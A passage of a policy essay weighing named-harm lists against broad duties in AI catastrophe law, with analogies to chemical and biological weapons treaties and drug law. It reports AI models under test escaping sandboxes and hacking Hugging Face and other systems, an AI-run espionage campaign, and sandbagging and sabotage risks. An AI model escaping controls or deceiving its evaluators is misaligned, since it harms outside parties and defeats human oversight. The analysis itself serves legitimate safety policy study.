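Still, a list may help a bill win votes. A company's lawyers can estimate the cost of a duty to test for biological weapons, but they will assume the worst about a duty to prevent "other grave harms". Legislators who disagree about most AI policy can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help someone start an epidemic. This is a good reason to accept a narrow bill when the alternative is no bill, but it doesn't show that the narrow bill would protect people better than a broad one if both could pass.

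### How developers choose their own categories

Under SB 53, large developers decide how to test for the dangers the law names, and describe their methods in the frameworks they publish. How a company chooses and defines its categories therefore affects how much protection the law provides.

#### OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI's December 2023 framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI described the list as "almost certainly not exhaustive". As one of the framework's five key elements, it promised a continual process for finding "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified.

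In April 2025 OpenAI adopted criteria for what it calls Tracked Categories, which it tests before each major release. A capability now qualifies only if its risk is:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
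- **Net new:** people couldn't cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

Three categories met the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also created five Research Categories, for which it promises to develop scenarios and tests. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real use.

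The search for unknown unknowns is no longer among the framework's main steps, and the 12-item change log doesn't mention its removal. OpenAI still promises to review its Tracked Categories periodically and whenever it learns "significant new information". That commitment is weaker, because OpenAI can keep it without looking for new information. In his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong".

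#### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework without even making it a Research Category. The top level of the 2023 persuasion scale was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". "Medium" meant about as persuasive as typical human writing. OpenAI's recent models had already reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

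OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on usage rules and misuse investigations instead. It did not specify which criteria persuasion failed, but severity is an obvious candidate, since someone could manipulate an election without killing anyone or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mowshowitz agreed that society had to respond to persuasive AI but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

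Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a new threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts", with severe harm as a likely result. Two leading companies reached opposite decisions about much the same danger, so criteria like these evidently leave a lot to judgement.

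Manipulation returned to OpenAI's public documents in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document lists harmful manipulation beside cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. SB 53 doesn't name manipulation, so OpenAI presumably included it because of the European code. The document also uses a harm threshold close to SB 53's, far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. In both cases, the law led OpenAI to cover more on paper than its own criteria did.

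#### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts with the catastrophic outcomes that the company wants to prevent. Meta works back to scenarios that could produce them and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. OpenAI credits the framework as a partial source for its own criteria. Although Meta's method begins with the harm, it still relies on a list of pathways, and staff can only list those they have thought of. "Uniquely" is also a strict condition, because a model does not uniquely enable a plan that an attacker could carry out with another tool, however much the model helps.

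Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also begins with severe harm. Google identifies the "main foreseeable paths" to it and sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. The current version covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for misalignment and models that speed up AI research. Google says it continues to assess whether severe risks may arise in other fields.

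Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, has recent thresholds for the production of new chemical or biological weapons and for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows how often a company can revise such definitions. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and in May 2026 it revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons. But a company can remove a danger from its list just as quickly, as OpenAI did with persuasion.

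### What the criteria leave out

OpenAI's criteria favour known dangers, because a risk counts as plausible only once someone has traced a path to the harm, and as measurable only once someone knows what to test.

| Criterion | A known kind of biological weapon | A means of mass killing that nobody has described |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Experts can trace how help leads to harm | Fails, because nobody has identified a pathway |
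| Measurable | Developers have tests | Fails, because nobody knows what to test |
| Severe | Could kill thousands or more | Unknown |
| Net new | Disputed, because some biological harm is possible without AI | Unknown |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, in the worst cases | Unknown |

An undescribed means can go untracked however dangerous it is. Suppose each of two dangers could kill 10,000 people, but scientists have studied one for decades and somebody noticed the other last month. OpenAI could track the first immediately, but the second would have to wait until someone had worked out a pathway and a test. The gap in evidence may then widen, because a company that tracks a danger pays for better tests of it, while nobody collects much evidence about the other. Research Categories are meant to help with this, but a danger has to have a name before it can become one.

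The criteria can exclude even a well-known danger. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons out of its Tracked Categories largely because it can't fully study their development outside a classified setting, but that difficulty is not evidence that the danger is small. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about nuclear weapons. Its later framework for SB 53 has a CBRN category, as the law's definition requires, but the upper tiers of OpenAI's scale describe only biological and chemical threats.

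A gap in the list can also lead a company to judge a model safe enough to release. Google's framework treats the risk of developing and releasing a model as acceptable if the model reaches none of the defined thresholds. Google reasons that such a model shouldn't be capable of contributing substantially to severe harm, but that follows only if the thresholds cover every serious route to such harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave most of the companies it covered scores near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, though it assessed published documents, so some companies may do more than they have promised.

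One defence of the lists is that they name broad fields rather than particular methods. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the "Critical" level for capabilities that could open "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". A new kind of biological threat would therefore count, even if nobody had described it when OpenAI wrote the framework. The lists still don't cover an attack that falls outside all of their fields.

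### Would a broader duty produce only paperwork?

Supporters of the criteria can reply that if nobody can test for a danger, a regulator can't tell how well a developer has guarded against it. Careful and careless companies will both file a few pages of assurances, and the careful ones may take staff away from biological testing to write them.

OpenAI's framework of May 2026 offers some support for this in how it treats manipulation. It sets out three tiers, with examples, for each of cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but manipulation gets no tiers and only one short paragraph, which describes the company's approach as "exploratory". OpenAI may be right that monitoring after release works better for manipulation than testing before it. But so far the framework says very little about manipulation, even though it is a danger that people have at least described.

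Developers sometimes take precautions without a conclusive test. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage human work, and it had committed to doing the same for later models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. OpenAI has treated some models as past a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had crossed it. Both companies could take these precautions because they had already described the danger.

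Nobody can verify a company's assurance that no unlisted danger exists, but a regulator could at least check whether the company looked for one. A law could require developers to give outside experts access to each new frontier model for a set number of weeks, let them pursue dangers that are not on any list, and record what they found. OpenAI's promise to search for unknown unknowns was a voluntary version of this, and the company was free to drop it. Some searches would be perfunctory and others would find nothing, but an inspector could still verify who had access, for how long and what they reported.

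## The argument from unanticipated catastrophic misuse

A search for unlisted dangers is only worth the trouble if there are some to find. Critics of named-harm rules think there are, and their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A general-purpose model can serve ends that its makers did not foresee.
2. The means of mass harm that people know about are not all the means there are.
3. AI that speeds up science may reveal new ones.
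4. Listed dangers attract safeguards, so determined attackers turn to unlisted ones.
5. Therefore a list misses a growing share of the risk.

Lawmakers can add a well-known danger, such as cyberattacks, to a list that omits it, but they can't add one that nobody has described. The argument therefore has to rest on undescribed dangers to show that lists are the wrong tool, and not just that some lists are too short.

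### General capability has unforeseen uses

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues defend the first premise in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), calling it the "unexpected capabilities problem". A language model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved suddenly. Developers can't test for every skill because there are too many possible tasks. Models also become more capable after release. For example, users discovered that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step, and a model can do more when given a calculator and a search engine. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do.

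Researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are. A more basic objection is that a new skill is rarely a new kind of danger. Answering questions in Farsi is harmless, and a model that unexpectedly improves at biology makes a listed danger more urgent without adding to the list. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation, launching unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control. They called these only "a few salient possibilities", but developers' lists in 2026 still consist largely of the same items. So far, the timing of new capabilities has surprised people more than the kinds of capabilities that appeared.

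One reply is that developers can't tell what people want a model's help for. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the same copywriting skill can produce a company's internal newsletter or a propagandist's leaflets. Someone with a plan that nobody has thought of is unlikely to explain it to a chatbot, and their requests may all look harmless. This supports the premise, but it is a problem for broad rules as well as narrow ones, because a developer who can't recognise a harmful plan can't refuse to help with it, even if the law covers it.

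### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck, and that it cannot put back a ball it has drawn.

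Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. When the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. It turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if any science student could have made a bomb from common materials. In a large population, a few people want to destroy a city, and they would have had the means.

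The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at stopping individuals from causing it and at governing the world together. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

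In the simplest version of the urn metaphor in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, every ball's colour is a complete surprise. Real inventions usually provide some clues, so Bostrom suggests imagining that the balls have textures that partly reveal their colours. Without such clues, he notes, it would make no sense to try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. If experts can partly foresee a technology's dangers before it is invented, they can also put it on a list.

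Experts do sometimes misread the clues. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, and the fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But the scientists were wrong about the size of a known danger, which any list that named nuclear weapons would have included.

A better defence of the premise is that it doesn't require a black ball. Bostrom's threshold is 15 per cent of the world's population, or more than a billion people, while SB 53's is 51. A new way to kill a few hundred people would be only a grey ball by Bostrom's standard, and people have already invented many of those. Some existing means of mass harm are also missing from the statutory lists. Chin notes that experts sometimes add explosives to the four CBRN categories, but SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not. If someone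 used a model to help plan a bombing that killed 60 people, neither definition would cover it.

Bostrom also describes dangers that don't involve a malicious individual. Powerful states might gain a strong incentive to strike first, researchers might cause a disaster by accident, or millions of people might each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as in a much worse version of global warming. Adding pathways to SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act would not make them cover that last kind of harm, because both require the damage to come from a single incident.

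### Faster science

Some people expect AI to fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that this could produce entirely new kinds of weapons faster than anyone could build safeguards against them. It points out that only twelve years passed between the first theory of nuclear weapons and their use on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. At ten times the speed, that would take about 14 months, and a legislature can easily take longer to amend a statute. 80,000 Hours also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks by 2120. This is one careful person's judgement, since nobody has the data to calculate such a figure.

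The obvious objection is that a weapon still has to be built after someone thinks of it. Szilard's idea became a bomb only after an enormous government programme, and AI would speed up building factories less than it would speed up thinking. Faster science should also bring better vaccines and better ways to detect attacks. 80,000 Hours itself thinks that large companies and governments are more likely than terrorists to control any AI able to create new weapons of mass destruction. If the danger is a foreign government's weapons programme, a California law about developers' safety plans won't do much to prevent it.

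The argument also has little direct evidence. Chin wrote in September 2025 that nobody had credibly claimed that AI models were suggesting previously unknown pathways to biological weapons. Models have improved a great deal since, so this may soon change. Anderljung and colleagues cite a study in which a specialised drug-discovery system generated designs for toxic molecules that were new to chemists. But a weapon made from one of them would still be a chemical weapon, a category the lists already name.

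Defenders of the premise can answer that timing matters as much as the eventual balance between attack and defence. A vaccine that arrives two years after the weapon is too late for many people. Terrorists also don't need to own an advanced model if they can steal one or get round its safeguards. It is plausible that AI will reveal new means of mass harm, but the case rests on forecasts and analogies.

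### Whether attackers turn to unlisted means

If developers guard only against the dangers that the law names, people who want to do harm may look for help with methods it does not name.

This sounds right, but it is hard to find evidence that attackers switch weapons because an AI model refuses to help with one. Anderljung and colleagues warn that malicious users may constantly try to evolve their attacks, but they are writing about people who find new ways past a model's safeguards. Someone who keeps trying to get forbidden help with a biological weapon hasn't switched to another weapon.

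Evidence from past groups gives the premise only limited support. As Bostrom notes, both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons. This shows some flexibility, but almost every list names both kinds of weapon. Drafters name them for the same destructive power that attracts such groups. An attacker also can't simply switch to a means of killing that nobody has thought of, because someone would first have to invent it.

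Attackers are more likely to switch methods when the law's list omits a known one. Someone who would settle for killing 60 people has more options than someone who wants to kill 60,000, and most of them are old and familiar. A developer that spent its whole safety budget on biology because the law named nothing else might make switching easier. But lawmakers could add the missing methods to the list.

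### A growing share of a smaller risk

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is a weaker objection to lists than it sounds. Suppose AI-assisted attacks would kill an average of 100 people a year in some country, 90 by listed means and 10 by unlisted ones. If a law leads developers to adopt safeguards that prevent four-fifths of the deaths from listed means, it prevents an average of 72 deaths a year.

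| | Deaths by listed means | Deaths by unlisted means | Total | Unlisted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Safeguards, and nobody switches | 18 | 10 | 28 | 36% |
| Safeguards, and some attackers switch | 18 | 25 | 43 | 58% |

If no attackers switch, the share of risk outside the list more than triples because the safeguards reduce the risk on the list. If enough attackers switch to cause 15 more deaths, most of the remaining risk is outside the list, but the list still prevents a net 57 deaths a year. The list would do more harm than good only if switching caused more than 72 extra deaths.

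If the list works, the unlisted share should therefore grow. That growth is a reason to pay more attention to unlisted dangers over time, but not a reason to repeal the list.

The example assumes that somebody knows how many deaths a year to expect from unlisted means. If those means carry a small chance of killing millions, 10 deaths a year could be far too low. Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, recommend starting with targeted measures in fields such as biotechnology, but warn that these cover "only special subsets of scenarios". How much this gap matters depends on how dangerous the other scenarios are, which nobody can measure.

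### Three events from 2025 and 2026

Recent events provide a partial test of this argument. If the worst misuse of AI tends to be something nobody listed, some of the most alarming incidents so far should have fallen outside even the longer lists.

#### The espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimates that AI performed 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

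A rule limited to biological weapons would not have covered this attack. SB 53's definition probably wouldn't have either, because people chose the targets and gave further directions during the attack. This is arguable, because Anthropic describes the attack as carried out "without substantial human intervention". The FRONTIER Act would cover the pathway if the attackers' system counts as a "cyber weapon".

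The harm threshold is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic reports no deaths and gives no figure for damage, and it is doubtful that copying a company's files damages property. SB 1047's catch-all wouldn't have helped, because it required harm of comparable severity. The campaign could still matter under SB 53, which applies to foreseeable risks. A group that can steal data from a chemical manufacturer might next try to sabotage it, and a developer that has seen the theft can hardly call the sabotage unforeseeable. But SB 53 would cover that risk only if the model might act without meaningful human oversight.

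#### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being asked to, so "misuse" describes the incident poorly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models were undergoing internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model used only internally. It found no malicious intent and said the models were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", as Fortune (2026) reported.

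Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the breach, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and that its agents also got into other companies' systems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions, as of security. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the research firms METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so the outside evidence covers a shorter period.

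A list of biological weapons would not have covered this event either. But SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act name loss of control and cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight, and the breach appears to fit both descriptions. It was not severe enough to meet their thresholds, since it caused no known deaths and no known damage close to $1 billion.

#### GPT-6 Astra

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber capabilities. OpenAI's designation was a judgement about what the model could do and, unlike the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face breach, involved no victims.

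If OpenAI's judgement is right, the possible harm is far above the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, because OpenAI's standard for severe harm is much higher than that threshold. A law that named only biological weapons would still not cover that harm. SB 53 would cover only attacks that Astra carried out without meaningful oversight, while the FRONTIER Act would probably also cover attacks that a criminal directed.

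#### What a list would have covered

| Event | Rule limited to biological weapons | Longer list | Harm threshold ($1 billion or more than 50 casualties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Misses it | SB 53 probably misses it; the FRONTIER Act may cover the pathway | Not met, on the reported facts |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Misses it | Both cover the pathway | Not met, as far as is known |
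| Astra's "Critical" rating, 2026 | Misses it | SB 53 covers part of the risk; the FRONTIER Act covers most of it | Met by the possible harm, if OpenAI is right; no actual harm |

These events are good evidence against a law that names only biological weapons, but they aren't evidence that some dangers would be missing from every list. They all involve hacking, and Anderljung and colleagues had named both cyberattacks and the evasion of human control three years earlier. SB 53's gap for attacks that people direct is a drafting problem, which the FRONTIER Act largely fixes with two words.

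An outcome-based rule with the same threshold also would not have treated the espionage campaign or the Hugging Face breach as a catastrophe, because neither did enough damage. Lawmakers who want to cover incidents of that size need a lower threshold, or reporting duties that don't depend on a threshold.

### Dangers that every list misses

Mirror life comes closer to being a danger of this kind. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such organisms could pose an extraordinary threat. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and Jassi Pannu, who later testified to Congress about AI and biology. Two of the authors write in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be possible within 10 to 30 years, and that some of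 the scientists had spent years working towards the technology.

They had been sceptical of the danger at first, according to *Considering risks of “mirror life” before it is created* (2024), a release about the article. They came to believe that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the risk is smaller than they fear, and that this restriction would have little effect on beneficial research. They also asked other scientists to scrutinise their findings.

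If lawmakers had asked leading biologists ten years earlier to list catastrophic dangers, they might well have omitted mirror life, since some of those biologists were trying to make it possible. Experts can evidently overlook a grave danger in their own field for years. But scientists recognised this danger without any reported help from AI, and it remains hypothetical.

Some treaties go further than broad categories and use general prohibitions. Existing lists would cover part of the risk from mirror bacteria, since a weapon made from them would presumably be a biological weapon. But SB 53 would not cover a model that helps a well-meaning laboratory create mirror bacteria for research, because nobody is making a weapon. SB 1047's catch-all would have been more useful there, because it applied regardless of the user's purpose.

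The amount of warning matters as much as the danger itself. Scientists warned about mirror life at least a decade before anyone could build it, which is enough time for an official to add it to a list, if the law gives any official that power. The world had twelve years of warning about nuclear weapons, though for most of that time few people knew what was coming. Bostrom and van der Merwe imagine a much shorter interval, in which researchers publish a new technique and a blogger explains two days later how anybody could use it for mass destruction. No legislature could amend a list in two days, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would help only if the new danger fit a listed category.

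The evidence for dangers that every list misses is therefore thin. Such dangers can exist, since nobody in 1930 could have listed the atomic bomb, but history doesn't show how often they appear. There is no well-documented case of an AI model revealing a means of mass killing outside the categories people already list. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from Chinese and foreign institutions, reaches a similar view of catastrophic AI risks in general. It finds that criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already caused harm, but that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain "insufficiently understood".

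A danger stops being unanticipated once someone describes it, so evidence for unanticipated dangers would be thin whether or not they exist. Mirror life was unanticipated until a few scientists became worried about it, and now anybody can put it on a list. The lack of current examples is therefore weak evidence that no such dangers exist, but it also can't be remedied by people who believe in them, since any example they described would no longer be unanticipated.

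### Can an unnamed danger justify any rule?

Sceptics can base a serious objection on that last point. If nobody has to describe the danger, the argument could support any rule, because there would be no way to show that a precaution is excessive.

Bostrom's paper shows that this reasoning can lead to universal surveillance. He argues that general protection against inventions that would let individuals destroy cities would require states to monitor everyone closely enough to stop an attack during its preparation. He imagines every citizen wearing a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. If it cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output. Bostrom doesn't recommend building the system, and acknowledges that he says almost nothing in the paper about its possible downsides.

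A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, defends him against the charge that he simply favours mass surveillance. The commenter points out that Bostrom considers surveillance necessary only if someone invents something so powerful that a single malicious use could kill billions. Bostrom also writes that the strength of the case for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. This principle is sensible but settles little without an estimate of that probability. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent will support very different laws from someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent, and neither has data that could persuade the other.

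*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) draws on the work of the legal scholar Julia Black to make a related distinction between risk, where a regulator can estimate the probability and impact, and deep uncertainty, where neither can be calculated. Fry argues that some AI technologies fall into the second category, and criticizes legislation such as the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by their level of risk. But deep uncertainty is equally a problem for broad duties to prevent catastrophe. A meat inspector can test a carcass for the bacteria that cause food poisoning, but an inspector ordered to test for anything else that might be wrong with it would not know when to stop.

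A rule that delays a model because it might reveal an unknown weapon may also delay an unknown cure. Bostrom would reply that one technology that destroys civilisation could outweigh any number of beneficial ones, because nobody would survive to enjoy them. That reply is strong when civilisation is at stake, but much weaker when the harm is 51 casualties.

Supporters of broader rules can accept most of this and still defend a limited conclusion. Some precautions have a known, modest cost and are useful whatever the danger turns out to be. Anderljung and colleagues propose that outside experts examine models before release, and that developers monitor released models and repeat their risk assessments when they learn something important. A legislature could also protect employees who report a grave danger that isn't on the list. These measures help people notice and describe a danger, so that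 a regulator can then ask how likely it is and what would prevent it.

Bans and indefinite delays are much harder to defend on the same basis. Before a legislature imposes any duty because of dangers nobody has named, it could ask what would persuade it to repeal that duty. Five years of reports that reveal nothing new might justify repealing a reporting rule, but it is hard to think of any result that would justify repealing a ban on models that might enable something nobody has imagined.

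## Lists and general prohibitions in weapons, drug and pathogen law

Two treaties already ban weapons that nobody has invented yet. Their drafters faced much the same problem as legislators writing AI law, because a list of banned substances goes out of date as soon as a chemist makes a new one. Drug and pathogen regulators have struggled with this too, and their experience shows some of the benefits and drawbacks of general rules.

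### Weapons treaties that forbid a purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, such as protection against disease. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. The Convention contains no list of diseases, and the ban applies whatever the agent's origin or method of production, so it would cover an organism engineered next year.

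The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same idea to toxic chemicals, with inspections run by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under Article II, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that prohibition is therefore the default, and that the treaty is meant to cover future chemicals as well as known ones.

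The second condition makes purpose easier to judge, because an inspector can infer it from evidence such as orders and equipment. A dye factory with 20 tonnes of a toxic ingredient can show its orders for dye. Someone who keeps the same amount in a barn, with no customers and no equipment for making dye, will find it hard to claim a peaceful purpose.

The criterion also covers ordinary chemicals. Attackers in Syria's civil war used chlorine, a common industrial chemical that is on none of the treaty's lists. Factories may lawfully hold chlorine, but it becomes a chemical weapon under the treaty when someone intends to kill with it.

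The treaty also has lists, three schedules of chemicals that determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* specifies that the schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Inspectors could not visit every business that handles something poisonous, so they need a list to decide where to start.

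The Biological Weapons Convention has a general ban but no such inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The wording clearly covered the programme, but nobody had the power to inspect it. Inspections might not have found it either, since a laboratory can hide a biological programme more easily than a factory can hide tonnes of chemicals. Still, the case suggests that broad wording can't be relied on for protection without a way to check compliance.

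### The Salisbury poisoning

In March 2018 someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The poison belonged to a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed before the treaty took effect and that the treaty's schedules did not include. The OPCW confirmed the poison's use, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

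The poison was illegal despite this omission. Assassination fit none of the four permitted purposes, so the general ban had covered the poison for 21 years before the attack. The omission did leave a gap in oversight, because states did not have to declare the poison and accept inspections, as they must for the most dangerous listed chemicals. If the schedules had defined chemical weapons, Britain would have had to argue that the treaty should have banned the nerve agent, even though it did not.

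Changing the schedules took longer than the formal procedure suggests. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one proposal and Russia made another. According to CBW Events (2019), which reports on the treaty's meetings, Russia and Burundi each objected to one of the proposals in April 2019, so the decision went to the full conference of member states. The conference approved changes on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2019). These were the first changes to the schedules since the treaty began.

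That was 27 months after the poisoning, even though the treaty's lists are unusually easy to amend. No state had to ratify the changes (OPCW 2019), which bound every member 180 days after formal notification. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable procedure, and no general clause to cover a new danger while Congress debates an amendment. The delay mattered less in the chemical case because the treaty's general ban applied throughout.

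The ban gave other governments a clear legal basis for calling the attack a violation, which is worth having, but it didn't prevent the attack because the attackers were evidently willing to break it.

### Bond v. United States

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must make its prohibitions part of their own criminal law. The American statute outlaws possessing or using toxic chemicals except for peaceful purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014). Neither the statute nor the treaty sets a minimum amount of harm.

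Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, tried to injure her husband's lover with toxic chemicals. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons statute, and an appeals court upheld her conviction.

In 2014 all nine Supreme Court justices ruled in her favour, though for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, called her offence "a purely local crime", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says*. The US constitution leaves most such crimes to the states, so Roberts wanted a clear sign that Congress had meant to cover them, and he found none. SCOTUSblog reported that the majority thought state law could handle the case. Roberts also wrote that, on the government's reading, a parent who thought of poisoning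 the family goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

Justice Antonin Scalia argued in a separate opinion that the statute's words plainly covered Bond and that it was unconstitutional as applied to her. The majority avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute more narrowly, as *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* explains.

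Bond v. United States is a weaker argument against broad AI laws than it first appears. The statute covered a thumb burn because it had no harm threshold. SB 1047's catch-all required harm on the scale of the catastrophes the bill named, so a prosecutor could not have used it against someone like Bond. The majority also relied on the division of power between Congress and the states. A state law would not raise that issue, and a federal law limited to mass killing would hardly intrude on the states' handling of local crime.

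The unpredictability of the result is more worrying. The majority and Scalia read the same definition but disagreed about whether it covered a simple set of facts that had already happened. A developer that has to decide in advance what "other grave harms" means would have no facts to apply it to, and perhaps no court decision to follow.

### Drugs designed around the list

Critics of AI lists expect attackers to switch to unlisted means, as drug makers already do. When a government bans a drug, chemists alter the molecule slightly and sell the result legally until the government bans that too. The evidence for such switching is therefore much stronger for drugs than for weapons. Sellers switch because they can give customers much the same effect without risking prison, but someone planning a massacre will break the law whatever means they choose.

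#### The US Analogue Act

With the Analogue Act of 1986, Congress tried to stop drug makers from evading the lists by slightly altering banned drugs. The law treats a substance meant for human consumption like a banned drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest lists and its effect is similar or stronger. The Act still depends on the lists, because they supply the drugs with which a new substance is compared.

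Defendants have argued that "substantially similar" is too vague. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado accepted the argument for one substance, partly because scientists didn't even agree on a method for judging similarity. Appeals courts have generally rejected such challenges. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the substance was illegal, or knew the features that made it so. The Court added that such a requirement reduces concerns about vagueness, since it protects people who break the law without realising what they have.

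SB 1047's "comparable severity" extends a list by comparison with the items on it, as "substantially similar" does in drug law. A court can compare two death tolls more easily than two molecules. But the severity test is harder to apply in advance, because a developer has to compare harms that haven't occurred, while a chemist can examine a molecule before selling it.

#### The UK Psychoactive Substances Act

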